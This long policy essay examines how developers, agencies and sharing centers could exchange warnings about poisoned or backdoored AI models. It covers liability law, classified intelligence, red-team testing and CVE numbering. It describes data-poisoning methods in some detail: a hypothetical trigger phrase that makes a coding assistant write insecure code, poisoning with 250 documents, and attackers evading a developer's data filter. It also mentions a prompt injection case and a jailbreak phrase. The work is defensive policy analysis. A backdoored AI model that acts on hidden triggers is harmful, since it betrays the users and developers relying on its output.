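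The defendants disagreed about how much legal help they needed. In the essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. The plaintiffs don't object to AI companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A center that Congress had authorized would therefore be a less attractive target for a lawsuit than private calls between executives.

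### A bill for AI security

Two senators and two representatives, from both parties, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on July 23, 2026. It would protect AI companies from antitrust claims when they share information or help each other reduce six kinds of risk. Just Security supports the bill. Just Security's writers had developed their own proposal through the Law Reform Institute, and they advised the bill's sponsors.

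The bill might cover fewer reports of poisoned models than its name suggests. The six risks it covers include theft or weaponization of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with making weapons, certain serious risks to critical infrastructure, and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or shut down an AI system. Vulnerability to unauthorized access counts only if it poses one of the other risks or if one of the four countries directs the access. The "heron ledger" backdoor might qualify if a Chinese agency had planted it or if the payment system belonged to a major bank, but probably not if a criminal had planted it to rob a mid-sized retailer.

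A developer that has just found a backdoor usually doesn't know who planted it or who the target was, so it couldn't tell whether the bill applied. It would also have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. The 2015 sharing law requires neither a foreign attacker nor a minimum amount of harm, so it suits early warnings better. To cover poisoned models, Congress could add data, training processes and model weights to that law's definitions. The new bill would matter more for joint decisions, such as delaying a release, because it also protects some of those.

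### What happened when the law lapsed

The 2015 sharing law and its protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). If companies share mainly because the law protects them, reports should have fallen sharply during the lapses and recovered afterward.

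A legislative staffer quoted by CNAS predicted "maybe an 80 to 90 percent reduction" in the flow of threat information if the law expired. Staff at a sharing center would almost certainly have noticed a drop that large. But Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. He has some credibility on this point because he wants Congress to renew the law and co-wrote the CNAS article, which warned that sharing would decline sharply without it.

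Still, this is a poor experiment, for several reasons:

- Daniel was describing a whole year, for most of which short extensions kept the law in force. Nobody seems to have published counts of reports for the lapses themselves.
- Six weeks is a short time, and three days is almost nothing. Companies could reasonably have expected Congress to restore the law soon.
- The first lapse coincided with a federal government shutdown, which could have reduced sharing by itself.
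- The means of sharing survived. CISA had promised to keep its automated feed running, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) reported, and companies kept their protection for anything they had shared earlier.
- The Cyber Threat Alliance's members are security companies, whose business depends on threat information. A bank or an AI developer with more cautious lawyers might have reacted differently.

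The lapses may have delayed reports without preventing them. In MeriTalk's *Shutdown Leaves Cyber Info Sharing in Legal Limbo, Experts Warn*, a former senior CISA official said the first lapse wouldn't cause immediate disruption, but people with new indicators would have to consult their company's lawyers before sharing them. If that took two days, a monthly count of reports would look almost normal, but many indicators would arrive too late to be useful.

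This would also fit a letter that 35 industry groups wrote to Congress on November 1, 2026, described in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The groups argue that the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty, and that speed matters more now that AI can find and exploit software flaws so quickly. They represent companies that benefit from the protection, and their letter doesn't measure the effect. A center could test their claim by recording when a member first noticed a problem and when the member reported it, then comparing the delays before, during and after a lapse in the protection.

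A few days' delay would usually matter less for poisoned pages than for an attack in progress, unless another developer was about to train on those pages.

Daniel also thinks the law's uncertain status may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share, which is a bigger worry for an AI-ISAC. Banks have been exchanging warnings since 1999, and their staff know which reports their lawyers will approve. Nearly every member of an AI-ISAC would be new to reporting poisoned models, and its lawyers would be deciding for the first time whether to allow it.

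### The fight over renewal

As of early December 2026, less than a week before the deadline, Congress had apparently not renewed the law. The current extension was part of a stopgap funding bill that became law on September 2. The House's version of the annual defense bill included a 10-year extension, but the Senate's didn't.

The dispute is about online speech rather than threat sharing. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, won't support a long renewal unless Congress also bars federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to how the agency CISA dealt with those companies under President Biden. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the law, which has the same acronym. The Trump administration wants a simple extension. Roll Call reported that the matter might pass to the next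 Congress, when Peters will have retired and Paul may be leading a different committee.

A renewal without changes would keep the existing protection but leave developers unsure whether it covers poisoned models. On November 20, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment of AI in cyberattacks and defense based partly on a multi-day meeting of experts. Several experts named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges, and the report includes better sharing of threat information among its 16 policy options.

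Experts told GAO that uncertainty over liability is a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily, according to Bureaucracy Times's account of the full assessment. GAO adds that the 2015 sharing law is older than generative AI, which makes AI-specific threats difficult to report, and offers long-term liability protection as an option. These are expert opinions, and GAO was mostly examining attackers and defenders who use AI, not attacks on the models themselves. But a company that hesitates to report an AI-written attack on its network will probably hesitate even more to report a backdoor in its own product.

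Homeland Security and the Justice Department could clear up some of this uncertainty without Congress. Homeland Security last updated its guidance on the law in November 2025, and CNAS found no mention of AI in it. The two agencies could add a page of examples, with their view of whether each qualifies: the address of a poisoned dataset, a trigger phrase, a scanner's score, and a description of a training run. Judges wouldn't have to agree, but a developer's lawyer could approve a report much faster with that page than with a ten-year-old definition. The guidance would be of little use if the law had expired.

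## Secret intelligence and companies without clearances

The 2015 sharing law mostly protects warnings that companies send to each other or to the government. Secrecy rules restrict the warnings that intelligence agencies can send to companies.

Suppose an American agency reads a foreign spy service's messages and learns that the service has planted pages containing "heron ledger" on a public code site. The coding assistant's developer could remove those pages from its training data in an afternoon. But if an alert gave the pages' address, the spy service might realize that someone was reading its messages and change how it communicates. The agency would then lose a source that could have warned of later attacks. It therefore classifies the information, and only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it.

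At the developer, only the head of security might have a clearance. That person could attend a secret briefing but couldn't tell uncleared data engineers which pages to delete. The agency could declassify the address, but its staff would first have to check what releasing it would reveal, and the next training run might start before they finish.

### What auditors found

For its September 2023 report *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, GAO asked 14 federal agencies and seven outside organizations what made it hard to share threat information. Thirteen of the 21 named limits on sharing classified or sensitive information, and the same number named a lack of money. Ten said information came late, and nine said it was too vague to act on.

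Transportation officials told GAO that only companies with cleared staff could attend some briefings. Secret reports also described attacks on American transport companies without naming them, and the Transportation Security Administration had trouble getting the names, so it couldn't warn the companies. A report about poisoning might also mention only an unnamed American AI company, but there are so few frontier developers that an official could warn all of them.

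In March 2022, the FBI shared information about attacks on election officials from October 2021. Secrecy may not explain the delay, because the attackers had sent emails with fake invoices and GAO lists the case under slow sharing, not classification.

In December 2025, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies (IC OIG) reported that in 2023 and 2024 the Commerce and Justice departments couldn't move threat indicators from classified networks to the unclassified ones that needed protection. The Treasury reported that threat information from other agencies was typically classified, and that declassified items often came without any context. One Treasury team received information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active.

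Despite these complaints, the inspectors general judged that agencies generally shared information in a timely way, and GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that the 2015 sharing law had helped. The complaints and these findings could both be right, because most shared indicators were never secret. The secret ones have been a problem since at least December 2019, when inspectors general named classification as a barrier, according to C4ISRNET's *How good is the government at threat information sharing* (2019). In 2023 the White House told the Director of National Intelligence to review the rules and consider more clearances by June 2024, but GAO found that the plan had no way to measure whether such steps worked.

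### Four ways around the barrier

The most direct solution is to give company staff clearances. The Department of Homeland Security authorized 256 for private-sector partners in 2023 and 396 in 2024, according to IC OIG. The FBI authorized 12 in 2023 and 19 in 2024, though seven of the 19 people were still under investigation. These numbers are small for all the industries involved, and they only measure access, so they don't show whether the clearances prevented any attacks.

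The departments with new AI duties have little experience with this. Commerce, the parent department of the AI testing body CAISI, authorized no such clearances in those two years and shared no threat indicators with the private sector. Treasury didn't authorize any either. According to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government*, Treasury now co-leads work on the government's classified test of models' hacking abilities and will run a clearinghouse for software flaws.

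A clearance also has to go to someone who can act on the intelligence. A security chief may understand the threat without knowing how the training data is organized, so a developer would do better to have at least one cleared engineer who can change that data.

A one-day read-in lets someone without a full clearance see a particular secret briefly. The FBI does something similar in certain operations, after a shortened background check. This could suit poisoning cases, because a developer might need a particular data engineer's help only once. But the engineer couldn't explain the problem to colleagues afterward. IC OIG also doesn't report how often the FBI grants such access or what came of it.

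Agencies can also write a tear line, an unclassified extract separable from a secret report. A Treasury office does much the same for banks. It takes intelligence about cyber threats, has the department's intelligence staff verify it, rewrites it at an unclassified level, and sends it out. Tear lines can reach far more people than clearances, but the agency may have to leave out the reasons for believing the warning. Developers would need those reasons less for a warning about a few web pages, which they can skip with little loss, than for one about a finished model.

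The most ambitious workaround, the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services program, let companies benefit from secret indicators without seeing them. The government sent the indicators to a few cleared internet providers, which compared them with their customers' traffic and blocked any matches.

The Pentagon tried this first, with defense contractors, in 2011. About halfway through the 90-day trial, the deputy defense secretary said it had already stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions, according to Miles's *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*. But later figures showed that of 52 cases of malicious activity the trial detected, only two came from National Security Agency (NSA) data that the companies didn't already have, according to ExecutiveGov, which cites the *Washington Post*. The two counts may measure different things, since one campaign can involve hundreds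 of attempts, but only the second shows what the secret data added. A Carnegie Mellon University study found that providers could be trusted with the data and that companies with weaker defenses could benefit most, according to the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*.

Homeland Security took over the program and opened it to other industries, but few companies joined. Handling the data required a secure facility and network upgrades, according to Federal News Network's *DHS finds classified cyber sharing program slow to take off*. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) counted 40 participating organizations, from only three of 16 critical sectors. Vetting a new provider could take eight months. One of the two working providers told the auditors that most of the information was unclassified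 and available elsewhere.

By October 2022 the program had about 15 participants. CISA closed it in December 2023 after deciding that the successes of classified indicators didn't justify the cost of the technology and staff they required. CRISP, the electricity sector's program for comparing network traffic with intelligence, is still running.

### What would change a developer's mind

Hersman points out that several think tanks want the government to share more intelligence with AI developers. In a poisoning case, each side is likely to have only part of the evidence. An agency may know who is trying to corrupt training data, but only the developer can check whether the attempt worked, because it has the access logs, the datasets and the weights.

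The next table lists what an agency might know and what a developer could do about it.

| What the agency knows | What the developer could do | Would a tear line be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign state wants to poison American models | Little that it shouldn't already be doing | Yes |
| The address of poisoned pages | Skip them in the next training run and search older data for them | Usually, if someone else could have found the pages |
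| The trigger | Test its models and filter customers' files | Perhaps not, if only the attackers know the phrase |
| The behavior the attackers want | Look for training examples that could teach it | Often |
| Attackers have copied the developer's data filter | Change the filter and recheck recent data | Perhaps, in a private warning |
| An engineer works for the attackers | Restrict the engineer's access and review past changes | Rarely |

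The information in the first row is the easiest to declassify and the least useful. Knowing which country is responsible might persuade a developer to spend more on security, but it doesn't help an engineer work out what to delete.

The fifth row comes from Banerjee and Aarne's scenario in which Chinese operatives break into a developer's network, learn how its data filter works, and publish text that gets past it. Even a filter that the attackers haven't studied may not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attackers need to publish 1,000 times as many. That would mean 250,000 documents instead of 250, which is still only about 0.0003% of the training text for a very large model. An exact address could therefore help more than a modestly better filter.

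An agency could hide a secret web address in a list of several thousand ordinary ones and ask every developer to search its training data for all of them. The engineers wouldn't need clearances, and anyone who saw the list would have trouble telling which entry came from a spy. If a sharing center ran the searches, it could also tell the agency whether the poisoned pages were in any developer's training data.

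This might work better than Enhanced Cybersecurity Services did, because companies could get most of that program's indicators elsewhere, and lists of poisoned pages are probably much harder to find. But there is no public evidence that American agencies have such a list. Before building anything secret, the agencies should check how much they know that developers don't.

### Foreign staff and foreign developers

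The United States generally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, but AI developers hire from all over the world. The engineer best able to recognize a poisoned dataset might be Canadian or Indian. This restriction caused fewer problems when most sensitive technology was in government laboratories and classified programs. Feith argues in testimony on counterintelligence that much of it has since moved to private companies, including frontier AI developers.

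Even unclassified information can be restricted. An industry council told GAO that American companies with an international presence can't always get material marked "For Official Use Only". If an agency wrote an unclassified list of poisoned pages but put that label on it, a developer with a foreign office might not receive the list.

Zelikow (2024) argues that AI threat assessment should serve a coalition of allies, partly because talent and supply chains are spread around the world. A British developer could then hear about poisoned pages from its own government's intelligence staff. DeepSeek couldn't learn of them this way, but the agency could still publish the pages' address once the major American developers had searched for it.

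### Should red-team results be secret?

Banerjee and Aarne also propose tests whose results the government would classify. Intelligence agency staff would try to break into a developer's systems, and private security firms would try to poison its models. The firms would attack a separate copy of the training setup, because attacking a real training run could waste millions of dollars. The firms would start with full access and knowledge of the defenses, then get less help in each round, to show how much protection is needed to stop them.

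The proposal follows the example of Eligible Receiver, a classified 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The team's success led to reforms and eventually to the creation of US Cyber Command. Banerjee and Aarne want to classify the AI results so that they don't become "roadmaps for adversaries", but participating companies would receive anonymized lessons.

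Secrecy is more justified here than for most software flaws. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, report on a workshop of experts from industry, government and universities. They point out that fixing a model may require expensive retraining or may be impossible, so developers may keep models in service despite known weaknesses. If the government published text that got past a developer's filter, attackers might be able to use it for months.

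Customers would be exposed for the same months, and if the results were classified, they wouldn't know it. A bank choosing between two coding assistants couldn't learn that testers had poisoned one in a week and failed to poison the other. The better-defended developer would also get no commercial reward. Musser and colleagues recommend that developers of high-risk systems, such as those that influence lending or medical care, prioritize transparency.

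Academics would no longer be able to repeat the tests and find mistakes. Much of what the public knows about poisoning comes from open experiments, including the finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model. TrojAI, the intelligence agencies' own research program, also published its methods and disappointing results.

Small open-weight developers might lose the most. They collect much of the same public text as frontier developers and may use the same free tools to filter it. If the testers found that a popular tool missed a certain kind of poisoned text, only the participating companies would hear about it, and everyone else would keep using the tool.

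The promise to share lessons anonymously would also be weak at first, because the pilot would include only one or two companies. A single company would have nobody to share lessons with, and if there were two, each would know that any lesson not its own came from the other. Officials could hide the source only by making the lessons too vague to be of much use.

Classification could even keep the test results from the developer's own engineers, many of whom would have no clearance. Those without one would have to redesign the filter without being allowed to read how the testers got past it.

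It would be better to treat the two kinds of test differently. Intelligence staff may use secret techniques to break into a network, so the government has good reason to classify those details. The private firms wouldn't need secret techniques to poison a test model, so an ordinary confidentiality agreement could keep their findings from attackers while letting the developer's engineers read everything. The agreement would give weaker protection than classification, since someone who leaks the findings would usually risk a lawsuit rather than prison. But the government could relax it more easily, by allowing publication after a repair or a fixed period. Musser and colleagues note that some weaknesses don't last long because developers update their models so often. Many of the details would therefore soon be of little use to attackers.

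The government could publish some results immediately, such as how many poisoning attempts succeeded and which general kinds of defense stopped them. It could also privately warn the maintainers of any public filtering tool that failed, whether or not they took part in the tests.

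## Whether poisoned models can be numbered like software flaws

People who receive a warning, whether secret or public, need a shared name for the problem. If one company reports "the login-page backdoor" and another reports "the payment-system trigger", a third may think there are two backdoors when there is only one. For ordinary software, defenders avoid this confusion with Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known flaw a number.

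### How a flaw gets its number

The nonprofit MITRE manages the CVE program under a contract with CISA. More than 530 organizations can issue numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). They include software companies, researchers and national response teams. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, is one of them.

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a flaw goes through these steps:

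1. Whoever wants a number asks the authority with the most suitable scope, which is often the maker of the product.
2. The authority decides whether the problem is a vulnerability, meaning a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.
3. If the flaw is already public and the authority refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body in the program decides instead and can tell another authority to issue the number.
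4. The authority publishes a record, at the latest 72 hours after it makes the number public.

The record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose, and link to a public page about it. One example, reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, is a flaw in GitLab, a software development platform. An attacker could steal the contents of a private discussion through prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in text that an AI system reads. The record lists three ranges of affected versions, one of which runs from 17.7 up to but not including 17.7.4.

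Scanners depend on those ranges. A scanner lists the software on a company's machines and compares the names and versions with the records. If it finds GitLab 17.7.2, it raises an alert, and the company can install 17.7.4 without anyone there having to understand prompt injection.

### Flaws, weaknesses, scores and techniques

Three other systems are easy to confuse with CVE. The table applies each to the coding assistant that writes insecure login pages when a file contains "heron ledger".

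| System | What it describes | What it would say about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | A particular flaw in a particular product | This assistant has this backdoor, in these versions |
| Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | A type of weakness | The model learned a hidden behavior from corrupted data |
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | How severe a flaw is, from 0 to 10 | A number based on how easy the attack is and how much damage it does |
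| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for attacking AI | The attacker poisoned public training data |

A single severity score would mislead nearly everyone here, because the backdoor is a disaster for the company that owns Heron Ledger and almost irrelevant to a company whose files never contain the phrase. Software has a milder version of this problem. At a July forum on AI held by the CVE Program (2026), Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said that a CVE record establishes that a flaw exists, but not whether an organization should fix it first.

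New types of weakness also take a while to enter the CWE list. According to CIRCL, the first contribution toward an entry for prompt injection came in March 2023, and contributors were still working on the original version in September 2024. Cisco describes a working group that now reviews proposed AI entries. Agreeing on terms is a problem across AI security, and Gekker and colleagues list harmonized terminology among their priorities.

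ATLAS copies the structure of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of ordinary hacking techniques. Krawczyk and colleagues rate ATLAS among the most mature sources on attacks against AI. It can help a developer plan defenses, but a company can't use it to check whether a downloaded model is poisoned.

### What the existing AI records cover

Many CVE records already concern AI products, but they mostly describe the software around a model. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality*, from the security company Expel, lists several for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. CVE-2026-21852 could let an attacker steal data, and CVE-2025-54795 could let one run commands. Installing a newer version of the program fixes both. Expel also found that scanning technology covered only 44% of the Claude flaws on its list, so a CVE number doesn't guarantee that a scanner will look for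 the flaw.

An older record, CVE-2019-20634, involves a model more directly. Proofpoint's email filter revealed its scores in message headers. Attackers could collect the scores, train a copy of the scoring model, and use the copy to write malicious emails that the real filter would rate favorably. This isn't a poisoning case either, because nobody had tampered with Proofpoint's model. No published record seems to describe a learned backdoor in a released model.

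*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) examined whether the CVE program was ready for flaws in AI. It used a group of AI agents to sort CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those involving the AI supply chain, and those describing attacks on models.

The program has been slow to settle its position. In December 2024, a board member warned that outside organizations might decide which AI flaws get numbers if the board didn't set guidelines (CVE Program minutes, 2024). The following month, the program's AI working group reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey on when to assign numbers (CVE Program minutes, 2025). The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) show that by October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook focused on prompt injection and on bugs in the software that loads model files, and that the group believed most problems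 arise in applications, not models.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should almost never get their own CVE numbers. NVIDIA suggests asking whether the model has failed at its intended job in a way that breaks a security promise, and whether a number for that particular model would help its users find and fix the problem. It thinks the answer to both is almost always no. A prompt that fools one model is usually an instance of something that works on most models, and the remedy is to control what the application lets people send to the model. NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberate poisoning that leaves a reproducible backdoor in specific weight files, because defenders can track those files.

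### Four cases under the CVE rules

In *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2020), Spring, Galyardt and colleagues used a thought experiment to explore what would happen if machine learning flaws got CVE numbers. They followed flaws in both learning algorithms and individual trained models from discovery through to response. They concluded that numbers could help connect academic researchers, who knew about the flaws, with the security staff who would have to deal with them. The same exercise can be tried on four specific cases under the current rules, in force since August 25, 2026. The rules forbid authorities to decide whether to assign a number solely because a product uses AI, so each case depends on the details.

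If someone uploads a new model file to Hugging Face that steals passwords when a user opens it, the file can't get a CVE number. The CVE Program lists flaws in products and excludes general-purpose code that is malicious by design. The file is malware, which a sharing center can already handle by sharing its hash.

If the attacker instead adds the same code to a respected developer's model and replaces the original, an authority may issue a number, because the rules allow one for a legitimate product that someone has made malicious. The XZ Utils backdoor, for example, received CVE-2024-3094. The program that opened the file might also qualify for its own number if it ran the hidden code when it shouldn't have. A scanner usually doesn't get a number just for missing a malicious file, because such tools are widely known to be imperfect.

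**A flaw in a training library** fits the numbering system for software flaws easily. Suppose a widely used library has a bug that lets an outsider change training examples while a model is learning from them. The library has code, versions and maintainers who can release a fix. One number covers every product that shares the faulty code.

After a company updates the library, its scanner stops raising alerts, but any model the company trained with the old version may still have a backdoor. The CVE record gives the scanner no way to find those models. The record would need to include advice to check them, and companies would need to know which library version they used to train each model.

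**One published model with a known backdoor.** Suppose the coding assistant's developer also offers the weights for download, and a researcher shows that "heron ledger" reliably produces the insecure login page. This seems to meet the definition, since an attacker can exploit the model to harm the integrity of its users' software. The rules don't require a patch or a faulty line of code. They also don't require that anyone planted the flaw deliberately, so a shortcut the model learned by accident might qualify if it had the same effect. NVIDIA would probably object, because it treats such shortcuts as ordinary model behavior.

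Some models would still fall outside the rules:

- A developer that catches a backdoor before release normally can't get a number, because the product was never publicly available. Its warning could still be very useful to other developers that collected the same pages.
- Flaws that someone built deliberately for research or education are excluded. PoisonGPT, which researchers uploaded as a demonstration, would probably not qualify, though anyone who had downloaded it unawares would want to know.
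- A phrase that only gets a model past its safety rules, like the one reported for DeepSeek's R1, is doubtful. An authority could compare the safety rules to an imperfect scanner, which people can be expected to get around.

The first numbering authority to consider the case may be the model's developer, which has reasons to prefer that no number exists. The developer can refuse to assign one, but the supervising body can overrule it once the backdoor is public. If a stranger posts a poisoned copy under a similar name, that person won't be a numbering authority, so a security company or one of the program's authorities of last resort would have to handle the case.

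Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a method that works on most models and isn't specific to one product. The numbering rules do cover designs that many products share. If the design can be used safely, each product that uses it unsafely gets its own number, and if it can't, one number covers them all.

The first option, applied to training on internet text, could produce a number for nearly every language model. The second would produce a single number that matches nearly all of them, so a scanner would raise the same alert everywhere and nobody could act on it. A method like this belongs in CWE or ATLAS.

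A case between the last two may matter most to a sharing center. Three developers collect the same poisoned web pages, and each ends up with a backdoored model. They share data but probably not faulty code, and an authority that is unsure whether they share faulty code should issue separate numbers. The three records might then have nothing in common, and the pages that caused all three backdoors would have no number because a web page isn't a faulty product.

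### Versions, descendants and hosted models

Even if a backdoored model gets a number, it may be hard to say which versions are affected. GitLab's record could give exact version ranges because a programmer changed the code in a particular release. A backdoor may instead weaken gradually as a developer keeps training the model. If the trigger works 95% of the time in the March version, 40% in June and 3% in September, it isn't obvious when the model stops being "affected". The rules let an authority mark a version as "unknown", but somebody would still need to decide how rarely the trigger must work before the label changes to "unaffected".

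It can also be unclear how many flaws a poisoned model has. Authorities should give separate numbers to flaws that can be fixed separately. If the poisoned pages taught the assistant two triggers, retraining without the pages would remove both, but filtering out one trigger phrase would leave the other working. Under the rules, an authority that can't decide whether flaws are separate should issue one number.

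Modified copies of a poisoned model are harder to number. When a developer publishes a model, other people fine-tune it for legal work or customer service, compress it to run on a laptop, and publish the results under new names. A backdoor may survive in some of these copies and disappear from others. One CVE number could arguably cover every copy that inherited the backdoor, if the authority that assigns it is willing to treat weights as shared code. But a scanner that looks for the original model's name won't find renamed copies. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat, a software company, told the CVE Program's forum that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers already make it difficult to work out which products contain a faulty component. Those products at least tend to come from companies that keep lists of components.

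Hosted models need different treatment because customers never have the files. The CVE format has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services, and a record may identify what was affected by date instead of version. The Proofpoint record, for example, uses a date range ending on September 8, 2019. With dates for the backdoored assistant, the company with the payment system would know which code to recheck. However, developers sometimes change hosted models without telling customers, and different customers may get different versions on the same day, so only the developer's records can show which customer had which model.

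Most of these records would also come without a patch. The fix listed in the Claude Code records is to install an update. With a backdoored model, users might instead have to stop using it or remove a certain phrase from their files. Vulnerability teams are used to tracking whether each machine has its update, and many of their tools would leave an alert open indefinitely if there were no patch to install.

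### A system already under strain

The people who run the CVE program may not want more work. The program published 48,171 records in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). In the spring, Jerry Gamblin, who tracks the figures, forecast about 70,000 for 2026. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported that the total had already passed 67,000 by mid-September. The average rose from 174 records a day in the first months of the year to roughly 315 a day between mid-April and mid-September. At the average pace for the year so far, the 2026 total would be about 94,000.

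AI is a major reason. GitHub alone had issued more than 7,000 numbers by early August, and CISA's team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Madison Ficorilli of GitHub said on a panel at DEF CON, a security conference, that the first four months of the year brought a stream of false AI-written reports. Reports are now mostly valid, but the false ones are harder to spot. Participants at the CVE Program's forum described tenfold increases in reports, backlogs and burnout. AI also saves them some work, such as drafting records, but speakers warned that models often overstate severity and pick the wrong CWE type.

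The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has similar troubles. The standards agency NIST runs it, adding details such as severity scores and machine-readable product names to CVE records. In February 2024 NIST sharply slowed this work, and a large backlog built up. Submissions to the database rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Starks. Edwards (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization* that NIST asked the public in August 2026 how to modernize the database.

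Funding has also been a worry, and CISA extended its contract with MITRE in April 2025 just before it expired. DiMolfetta's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) described a plan to write the agency's role into law through the annual defense bill. By August, officials were warning Congress against rules that would make the program less adaptable, according to DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

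Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led CISA's work on vulnerabilities, said in August that the program's finances were sound and that it would "find a way to scale". But Katie Noble, a member of the program's board, told one of the August conferences that the program couldn't keep up. In October, DiMolfetta's *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (2026) reported that Cerkovnik was leaving.

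A handful of backdoored models a year would add little to 94,000 records, so volume is a poor reason to refuse them. The scarce resource is expert judgment. An overworked authority can confirm many software bugs by running a short program supplied by the finder, but to confirm a backdoor it may need expensive hardware, a clean model for comparison, and someone who can tell a planted trigger from an accidental one.

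The program has given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary status as numbering authorities, which brings in some of the right people. But the pilot covers flaws that their models find in certain software, not problems reported in the models themselves.

CISA published a plan for better records in September. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on product identifiers, told Starks that the plan ignores the program's most important problem, which is that a large and growing share of new records have no machine-readable name for the software. If scanners can't reliably match records to ordinary programs, they will do worse with models that thousands of people have copied and renamed.

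### Formats and databases for AI

Nguyen, Morgan and Mittal (2022) built *CTI4AI*, a threat-reporting system specifically for AI, by extending STIX, the standard format that many sharing centers use for threat reports. They added fields for the kind of attack, the attacker's method, the people affected, how the model is hosted, and what it is used for. As a test, they slightly altered an image classifier's input images, which cut its accuracy from 90.74% to 44.41%, and wrote up the attack in their format.

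The example gives the model's general design, ResNet-50, and the public dataset it was trained on, but no hash or version for the model itself. A format for backdoors would need to add these identifiers. Their absence hardly matters for this attack, which works on many image classifiers, but a backdoor report that gave only the design would cast suspicion on every model built the same way. Extending STIX still makes sense, because centers could send the new fields through their existing systems.

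The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is closer to a CVE list for AI. Volunteers submit entries, and each gets its own number. In March 2026, Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports of specific cases, only two from 2025. AVID has a category for data poisoning but also covers bias and poor performance. One of the 2025 reports is about a model that judges the sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. Such bias matters, but a security team looking for attacks would have to sort through entries like this by hand.

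The AI Incident Database is much busier, with 1,366 incidents by March 2026. It records harm, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, so a dormant backdoor might never appear in it. Neither database lets a company check a model file it already has.

### A separate list of compromised models and datasets

A list built for that purpose would identify models by their files and their ancestry. If the coding assistant's weights were public, its entry might look like this:

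| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Files | The hash of every weight file known to contain the backdoor |
| Hosted versions | Product names and the dates each was in service |
| Parent | The model that the developer started from, if any |
| Descendants | Known fine-tuned or compressed copies, each marked affected, unaffected or untested |
| Data | The hash of the poisoned dataset, or the addresses of the pages |
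| Evidence | Who reproduced the backdoor, and how often it worked |
| CVE number | If there is one |

A company would first compare its model's hash with the list. If nothing matched, it would look up the model's parent and the parent's parent, and test its own model if either appeared. Models from the three developers that collected the same poisoned pages would have separate entries pointing to one dataset entry, so users could see the connection that CVE might lose.

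Suppose a backdoored model has 1,000 descendants, and the backdoor survives in 300 of them. A list of hashes would miss all 1,000, because fine-tuning changes the file. A list of ancestors would flag all 1,000, including the 700 clean ones. A test that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would then flag 270 backdoored models and seven clean ones, so about 97% of its flags would be correct. It would miss the other 30 backdoored models, and their users might be falsely reassured.

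Companies can trace a model's ancestry only if developers record it. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025) describes how to do this in stages. A developer first signs its model digitally so others can detect unauthorized changes. Later stages link the signatures of successive models into a chain that shows what each one came from. NVIDIA also prefers such methods for most poisoning cases.

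A serious objection to such a list is that an attacker who uploads a poisoned copy won't sign an honest account of its ancestry. The similarity hashing that Krawczyk and colleagues suggest might reveal an undeclared parent, but making it work reliably on AI models is still a research problem.

A wrong entry could ruin a small developer. Users might delete its model within hours, and many would never hear about a correction. CVE has a dispute process and can mark a record as disputed, but a list of compromised models would need a faster process and a rule that no model appears until a second team has reproduced the backdoor. The list would also do little for customers of hosted models, who can't see the models' hashes. Some companies would treat a model's absence from the list as proof that the model is safe.

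Someone would have to maintain a new list. AVID shows how easily a volunteer database can become inactive, and CVE shows that even a database the whole industry depends on can come close to losing its funding. A new list could also add to the confusion over names. The European Union avoided this by building its vulnerability database around CVE numbers. A list of models could likewise use a CVE number wherever one exists and issue its own only for the rest.

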